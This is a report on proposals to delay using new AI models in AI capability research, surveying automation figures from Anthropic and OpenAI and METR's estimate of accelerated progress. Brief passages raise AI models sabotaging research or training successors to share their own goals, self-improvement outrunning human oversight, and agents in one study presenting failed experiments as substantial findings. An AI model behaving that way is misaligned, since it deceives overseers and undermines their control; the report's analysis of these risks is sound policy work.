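# How Delaying the Use of New AI Models in AI Research Affects the Pace of AI Progress

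## What does it mean to delay a new model's use in AI research?

A waiting period is a fixed time after a new model finishes training during which its developer may not use it for capability research, meaning research intended to make future models more capable. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and a waiting period restricts that practice. It is one form of "pacing", the economics blog Noahpinion's term for deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities to allow time for other precautions.

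On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to waiting 14 days before using a new model in AI research. The same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring every company at the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days. The frontier is the highest general capability any developer has reached at the time, and a frontier model is one at or near it.

### From first experiments to release

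Work on a frontier model starts well before the big training run. Researchers train many small models to compare designs, data mixtures and training methods, and they keep whatever seems likely to work at a larger scale. The next stage is pretraining, in which a very large cluster of chips runs for weeks or months while a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The pretrained model has learned a great deal, but it is still a poor assistant.

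Reinforcement learning then trains the model to do useful work. The developer gives it tasks that can be scored, such as repairing a program until its tests pass, and adjusts the weights so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more likely. Next, staff and sometimes outside testers evaluate what the model can do, whether it would help with an attack, and whether it behaves as its developer intends. The company's own staff then start using the model for their work, which is called internal deployment. Release to customers usually comes last.

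In practice the stages overlap. Developers test partly trained versions, and they may continue reinforcement learning after staff have begun to use a model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months before releasing them. A new model begins to affect research when the researchers get it, even if the public doesn't have it yet.

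### Where existing models help

Coding is the most visible way models help with AI research. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though this does not necessarily mean they get eight times as much research done.

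Models also help with the other parts of the work. They write the programs that filter documents for pretraining, and they can produce synthetic examples and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. They make the mathematical operations on the chips more efficient, so the same hardware can do more training. An AI agent (a model that can run programs and act over many steps) can set up an experiment, launch it, restart it when it crashes, read the logs and suggest what to try next. Once a pretraining run is under way, its length depends largely on the speed of the chips, so a better assistant mostly shortens the work around the run.

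This produces a feedback loop. When a company finishes a model, its researchers hand over part of their work to it and get more done than they would have with the previous model. The next model therefore arrives earlier or is stronger, and can take on more of the work. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage that Lockwood reproduces, that the loop "is gathering steam month by month" and might be only one to two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next on its own. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI help.

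The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people use the term for different things. Scientific American describes it as the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. Amodei uses it for a spectrum, from mundane help such as data filtering to a model that builds its successor, which builds its own successor in turn, with no human intervening or understanding what is happening. He calls only that far end "full RSI", and thinks AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon. The broad usage fits waiting periods better, because a wait also slows partial, everyday help.

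### Four delays with similar headlines

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, covers four kinds of delay: the 14-day wait, a postponed pretraining run, a later internal deployment and a hold on general release. These delays interrupt a model's development at different points, and some of them barely affect the feedback loop.

During a waiting period, the company may test the finished model and, unless another rule forbids it, sell it. Researchers keep working on the next model, assisted by the best older model. If the wait is strict enough, customers could even get a model before the company's own capability researchers do, reversing the usual order. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, counts this in the policy's favour because society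 would have longer to respond.

Delaying pretraining postpones a model that does not exist yet, while every existing model stays in use, including for capability research. Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and has continued small-scale research and development in the meantime, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The run can use ideas developed during those weeks. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. This probably slows capability research too, but the effect is separate from that of the delay.

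A release delay keeps a new model from outsiders but not necessarily from the developer's own staff, who can use it to help build the next model from the first day. ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, since they do not slow the growth of capabilities. It treats limits on computing power and on the use of AI to automate AI research as a separate category. Anthropic's current hold on the general release of new frontier models is a release delay. Its postponement of one model's "full internal deployment" is closer to a waiting period, and may be stricter while it lasts if it bars some staff from using the model for any purpose.

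A full pause stops developers from improving frontier models, including those that only they can use. Customers would notice little at first. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people would go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini just as they do now. AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. Even then, some progress would continue. Engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company that expected the pause might stockpile training data to use afterwards. OpenAI's decision this year to halt its biggest training run for a few weeks was much narrower than a full pause, since it covered only one run.

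Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a claim that Zvi quotes and disputes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei proposes instead to limit how quickly AI models can be used to develop their successors.

### Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90

Amodei's essay of 30 November, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", describes two versions of the delay. Under Anthropic's own rule, the company will not use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the number of days may grow. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic may use the model for safety and security research during those 14 days if it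 has cleared the model as safe for internal use.

The legal version is one of five principles he wants in legislation. A company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of later models during an initial wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days", which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The other four principles cover mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

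The two descriptions differ in which models trigger the wait, as well as in the number of days. A model can advance the frontier slightly without having significantly greater capabilities, so a company that upgraded its models often and in small steps might trigger the legal wait only occasionally. That would depend largely on how an agency defined "significantly". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers it generous to assume that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement.

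Amodei's reasons start with time. A wait gives human researchers a chance to study what a new model is like before it has a hand in its successor. Even a short one stops a new model from going straight to work on the next generation, which is the fastest form of the loop and the one in which people would have the least opportunity to notice a problem. He compares the wait to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, as Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, report: it "limits the speed of the AI automation loop" and keeps the loop from accelerating out of control. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.)

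The larger aim of his September essay, the first "We Must Pace the Frontier", was to gain time for alignment, the work of getting models to act as their developers intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping in the essay that slowing down would provide "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A sixty-day wait is much shorter than that, so whether it serves this aim depends on how the delays add up from one model to the next.

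The exemption for safety and security work makes sense for these reasons, but someone has to decide which work qualifies and enforce the distinction. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software engineer, objects that Anthropic draws the line between capability work and safety work for itself. A regulator would also find the line hard to draw. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and expects companies to know far more than the regulator about which is which. For example, training a model to notice its own mistakes makes it both safer and better at programming. In a proposal for a related rule on computing power, the group suggests making companies publish the code and results of whatever they label as safety work, so that any company that mislabelled capability research would be sharing it with its competitors.

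Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, says that the group wrote about the waiting period before Amodei did, under the name "deployment lags". The version in its August proposals is far stricter than Amodei's. Companies would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finished training before using it to conduct or assist AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It also supports a wait for a reason largely unrelated to speed. A wait would postpone when researchers start relying on a model capable of sabotaging their work, or of training the next model to share its own goals instead of its developer's.

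Lifland calls a 60-to-90-day wait a good first step and asks for a longer one. He also sees some value in the 14 days, partly as practice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) dismisses the offer. He thinks a company that believes it may be on track to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

### Days of delay per day of waiting

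Häggström supports his complaint with a rough calculation. He assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. The six waits would then add up to 84 days, less than three months.

Calendar delay is how much later a given capability arrives than it would have without the wait. Dividing it by the length of the wait lets us compare rules that impose waits of different lengths. On Häggström's assumptions, each day of waiting causes six days of calendar delay, one for each generation. Gould and Bostock ran a simulation in which a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, or about 2.6 days per day of waiting. The two figures are only loosely comparable because their end points differ slightly, but much of the difference must come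 from Häggström's second assumption, which he makes deliberately in Amodei's favour. Research continues during a wait with the best model already in use, which in Gould and Bostock's account is only slightly behind the new one.

The ratio therefore depends on how much of the research the models do, how much each model improves on the last, how many new models the rule covers before the capability in question arrives, and whether time lost on one model also delays later ones.

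## How much of AI research work do frontier models now do?

By late 2026, Claude was writing most of the code at Anthropic, and AI agents were carrying out large pieces of the research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. People still directed the work, chose the problems and judged the results. Nearly all the figures on this come from the two companies, and they measure different things, such as lines of code or hours of running time. How much a waiting period slows research depends on how much more the new model would help researchers than the models they already have, which is harder to measure than any of these.

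### Lines of code

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Merged code is code accepted into the shared codebase, so the figure excludes scripts that researchers write for one experiment and then abandon. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Even for merged code, 80% is probably a little low, because the company's tracking misses some of what Claude wrote and the remaining lines include files generated by other programs rather than typed by people.

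Google has said that AI writes 75% of its new code. Most of Google's engineers don't work on AI models, so this is weaker evidence about AI research.

Estimates of how much work AI does depend heavily on the counting method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. (A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues can review before merging.) By the end of the period, 17% of the merged pull requests showed traceable AI use. The paper treats this figure as a minimum because developers can paste in AI-written code without leaving any sign of its origin.

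The eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic is also measured in merged lines, here per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026 as models became able to work alone for longer. Anthropic says that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity over quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to write them. Anthropic probably would not have let anyone spend four years on them, so it would be odd to count the fixes as four years of labour saved.

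Even eight times as much *good* code wouldn't mean eight times as much research. Suppose coding takes up half of an engineer's week, and AI makes it eight times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The engineer now finishes a week's work in a little over half a week, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Under Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites in its own account, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. At Anthropic, one of those parts is now human code review.

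Kwa (2026) nonetheless estimates from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, a result he gets in all of the several standard economic models he uses. Kwa works at METR, but he says that the estimate is his own opinion, that others there disagree with it, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The estimate also depends on today's code being as good and as concise as code written before 2025. If Claude uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the estimate is lower.

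### From "collaborates" to "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure called the R&D Automation Index, which rates many kinds of research tasks by how much of each Claude does. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. It calls this taxonomy a first attempt and has asked readers to point out missing tasks.

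The scale has six levels. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), a person gives a high-level prompt and supervises while AI does most of the task from start to finish. AL5 is full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as an AI system finding a problem, working out a solution, then building, testing and deploying it with no human involved.

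Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March, which would mean the rise took a month less.

The 26% is the share of work above a threshold, all of it supervised by a person, so it doesn't show what fraction of Anthropic's research progress Claude is responsible for. A threshold can also make a gradual change look abrupt. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them past the threshold at the same time.

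Anthropic's own models did the rating, working from Slack messages and other internal records. A model that gives Claude too much credit would inflate the result, though a constant bias would distort the level more than the trend. METR, an outside organization, later interviewed staff and examined internal data between August and October. It concluded that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, not as replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. This is consistent with the index, on which most of the work is still at "collaborates".

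### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge that it had met this definition. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

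OpenAI's AI agents still need a good deal of human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort its researchers' requests by how long a person would need for each, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. The success rates therefore overstate what the agents could have done alone.

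OpenAI also breaks down the text its agents produce by type of work, and high-level planning is a tiny fraction of it. This is weak evidence that people do nearly all of the planning, because a research plan is shorter than the code that carries it out. But it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, since a researcher can start four agents on four versions of the same idea and keep one result.

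Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, in an October study of its own workforce, Anthropic found that its employees' agents ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study, says these hours count computation and tool use, whether or not they produced anything useful. Agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer them. Setting up and supervising agents took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in those sessions would have taken an employee more than half the working week.

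Some of the better evidence from OpenAI is how often researchers ask colleagues for help, which can be measured without a classifier judging whether an agent succeeded. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels are down too, and the questions don't seem to have moved to another channel run by people. Researchers seem to be taking broken experiments to an agent first, and often that is enough.

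### Two papers that the agents could not write

The companies' figures come from everyday work, in which a person is always nearby to correct the agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without that help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. They gave the agent each paper's central question, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review what the agent wrote as they would any submission.

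One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. In both cases the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model usage, time on rented chips and full web access.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but they were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also handled all the engineering, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments without anyone's help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

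The agents did the research itself badly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tried out ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when they failed, and wrote up the failures as though they were substantial findings. Neither started over. They could request AI reviews of their drafts, which never recommended acceptance, but they responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

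Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software, in case their setup had held Claude back. They saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The core team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and it released the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check its interpretation. A more serious objection is that the agents had six days, while the original authors had months. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use the resources they had, and that the reviewers objected to poor judgment rather than a shortage of experiments. This reply works for Claude but less well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which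 spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left by the time it wrote the paper.

The test also leaves out the strongest models of the time, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, so outsiders could not find out how well it would have done.

Anthropic's own experiment from April 2026 had a very different result. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling on performance in around a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments themselves.

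The agents had more money in this experiment, but the larger difference is probably the score. People at Anthropic had chosen the problem and written the rule for scoring it, so an agent could find out quickly whether an idea had worked. Nobody can score a NeurIPS paper like that, and the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves whether they were getting anywhere. (The result of the April experiment also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.)

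How much this should worry people who expect AI to take over AI research depends on what that research mostly involves. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that in between, people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Researchers can score attempts to make a training program run faster, but they usually have no score for choosing which of forty small experiments to follow up with a large one.

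Anthropic has also tested this sort of judgment. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher was about to take a detour, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged the suggestions. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, but the human had gone wrong in all 129 cases. In 127 other cases, where the human's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers could therefore catch some mistakes by consulting a model, but a laboratory that let the model make all the decisions would probably do worse than it does now.

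### Doubling the output of a software company

The best independent evidence of AI's effect on a whole workforce comes from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025. Engineers were to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. The company set no limit on how much they could use the tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

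The company reached that level in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI caused only part of this increase, since output across the company was also rising for other reasons. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after that person started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general trend over time rather than an effect of AI.

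Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, but most of the gain built up gradually as the developer used it more. Developers may have been learning how to delegate, but it is uncertain whether heavier use caused the higher output, because developers who get more done will also use the tools more.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this one gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the extra pull requests included a high proportion of new features and bug fixes. He and colleagues still can't say what the added code was worth.

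Code review suffered. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but a codebase can become harder to maintain without anyone reversing a change.

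### Faster, or only feeling faster

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them may be unreliable. The standard example is METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them faster, but they were 19% slower with it, a result that He and colleagues cite among the earlier evidence.

A developer who watches an agent write a page of code in a minute will almost certainly notice the time saved, but the half-hour spent reading and correcting it afterwards probably feels like ordinary work. To answer the question properly, the developer would also have to imagine doing the same job without AI, which gets harder the longer it has been since they last did so.

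Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises another problem with Anthropic's polls of its own staff, which is that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Someone can now make six charts in the time one used to take, but the paper may have needed only one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic accepts part of this and expects the true gain was somewhat lower than its staff estimated.

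The 19% slowdown is now out of date, though the trial's lesson about self-reports holds up better. The trial tested experienced developers using early-2025 tools, before agents could work unattended for hours. Other randomised trials cited by He and colleagues found that developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. Kwa, also of METR, estimated a year after the METR trial that researchers at Anthropic had more than doubled their output. The tools had changed a great deal by then, but Kwa also used a different method, inferring the gain from a count of lines of code rather than running an experiment.

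### Share of the work and dependence

Suppose a research team works twice as fast with the newest model as it does without AI, and 1.9 times as fast with the previous model. Suppose also that either model would write 80% of the team's code. A rule against using the newest model would then reduce the team's output by 5%, but the share of code written by AI would stay at 80%. A rule against using any AI would halve the team's output.

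The share of work a model does is therefore a poor guide to a team's dependence on it, meaning the output the team would lose without it.

By April 2026, the software company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI in its own labels. But the main estimate by He and colleagues is that removing all AI tools would cut a developer's output by only about a third, because developers would go back to writing code themselves. Anthropic's situation looked similar in August. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the merged code, but the company did not believe that AI had made its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

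Both cases concern the loss of all AI, whereas a waiting period removes only the newest model. He and colleagues tried to measure what each new model had added at the software company, but they could not separate the effects of the three Claude models released during the study from those of developers using AI more heavily every month. When they tested an imaginary release in August 2025, a month with no launch, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

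In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, for security reasons. In the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, and other models took up about 85% of that decrease. The parallel with a waiting period is loose, because researchers were training and experimenting on these models, not using them as research assistants. We also don't know whether the substitute experiments were as valuable as the ones they replaced.

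An older model is a worse substitute for a new one on work the older model could barely do. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February and 26% in August, so researchers who had to return to February's models would presumably have had to direct much of that work closely again. A delay of 14 to 90 days would usually leave them with models less out of date than that. Some of the increase may also have come from researchers learning to delegate, a skill they would keep if they went back to an older model.

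Researchers can also depend heavily on a model for work that makes up a tiny share of the total. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible, which would normally have taken two or three days. The fix would add almost nothing to a count of merged lines of code. If the engineer had only had the previous model, and it could not find the setting, the jobs might have kept crashing for days.

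## How much faster do laboratories progress because of AI help?

Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI help probably explains most of the increase. This is the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal records.

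The doubling is an acceleration, meaning the present rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. A research speed-up is the rate of research with AI help divided by the rate without it. A company could accelerate without any research speed-up by hiring a thousand good researchers and giving them no AI. If a company's models had made its research three times faster for years, it would have a large speed-up but no acceleration. How much a waiting period slows progress depends on the speed-up, but acceleration is much easier to measure, so METR measured acceleration first and then investigated what had caused it.

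### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

The team got most of the data it asked for, according to Zvi, who reproduces a summary of it. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, and historical figures on how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models. The team also saw headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and records crediting individuals with particular advances. The two Anthropic researchers who probably know most about measuring the company's acceleration met the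 team often and collected data for it.

Anthropic turned down a few requests for information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team also never tried the unreleased models and had not asked to. The team's evidence on how good those models are comes from scores that Anthropic supplied.

### Two years of progress in one

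The team measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the answers) into one score. No single benchmark can measure progress for long, because models that once failed nearly every task soon pass nearly all of them. The index uses all the results together to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. This puts a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 on the same scale even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as results from enough other models link the benchmarks.

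On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew the graph puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

This estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out other choices in the analysis. One of those choices matters a lot, because an index like this has no natural unit. If a new model solves twenty tasks that the previous one could not, the size of that improvement depends on how much harder those tasks were, so the team had to assume how difficulty is spread across tasks. When they changed this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9,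 and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

So the index alone can't establish a doubling. The judgment of "around twice" also draws on other internal evidence, much of which isn't public, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff who worked on the project hold this view, but some disagree. Zvi notes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This is mildly reassuring, since people with those expectations had little reason to favor a high estimate.

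The comparison period is another weak point. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. When the team included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are, which would cast doubt on the 1.4, because heavy tuning by other companies would distort the combined trend.

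AECI also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which is where reinforcement learning works best, so progress may be slower on other tasks. Epoch AI, which designed the original index, looked for an earlier acceleration in four public measures and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Developers may not have focused their recent training on work under such tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

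Other errors would have the opposite effect. METR says that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates seem to have risen again recently. If so, an average over the twelve months since October 2025 would understate the pace at the end of that period.

### From a faster rate to a cause

A large acceleration at a company like Anthropic needs an explanation, because research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and a good part of AI progress comes from using more computing power. For progress to become twice as fast anyway, some other input would probably have to grow very fast.

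Computing power could explain the steeper trend only if its growth had sped up. Developers have used more of it to train each generation of models for years, so that growth already contributed to the earlier trend. If it continued at the same rate, it would tend to produce the same yearly gain as before. The team compared Anthropic's training compute over the two periods and is confident that its growth didn't speed up. This is probably the firmest step in the argument, because a company knows how many chips it used and for how long, though outsiders have to take the result on trust.

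Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told the team it was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. A new training method can also speed up progress without any AI doing research. Epoch AI links the acceleration in its three public measures to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train, using a method people invented, to work through a problem at length before answering. The team thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when Anthropic's progress picked up in late 2025.

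The case that AI sped up progress rests partly on timing and partly on what staff said. Anthropic's own index of automation shows that Claude took over much more of the research during 2026. Staff also described a plausible way for this to speed up the work. According to one researcher's account, related by Brinsa, an idea could once take a day or two of coding, so some experiments never happened, but with AI people now try far more of them. METR calls the interviews and surveys consistent with AI causing a doubling in the pace of progress, though they are probably also consistent with many smaller effects.

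From this evidence, the team guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff have no consensus on the share. Nobody could settle the question by experiment, because that would require a second Anthropic with the same people and chips but no Claude.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, not of its total progress. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without the added AI help, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18, so AI has multiplied the rate by 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6. If AI's share of the increase were only 50%, the multiplier would be 1.3. With the share at 80%, the low and high figures for the acceleration, 1.3 and 3, give multipliers of 1.2 and 2.1.

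These multipliers exclude any help Anthropic was already getting from AI before October 2025, so the full effect of AI is somewhat larger. I would still start from 1.6 rather than 2 when thinking about waiting periods, because a rule about AI use can't remove the acceleration that came from hiring.

So far AI has sped up research mainly by assisting people. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job. Staff told the team in the autumn that there were signs fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

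### Models the public has not seen

The estimate depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones by the codenames Anthropic gave the team. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The team could place such a model on the graph at the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

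Without these models, the last year's progress could look like a single jump. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that the difference between them was worth more than eight months of earlier progress. It converts the gain in index score into a rise from about 12 hours to 87 in the length of task a model can complete half the time. This estimate is an extrapolation from the index, not the result of testing Mythos Preview on 87-hour tasks. The jump was still large on any reading. Zvi doubts that it accounts for all of the year's progress, but accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have thought it did.

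A company might get a jump by training a much larger model and then go back to improving at its old pace. A steeper trend suggests that the way it does research has changed. The newer unreleased models scored too high for a jump alone to explain, so they are important evidence of a steeper trend.

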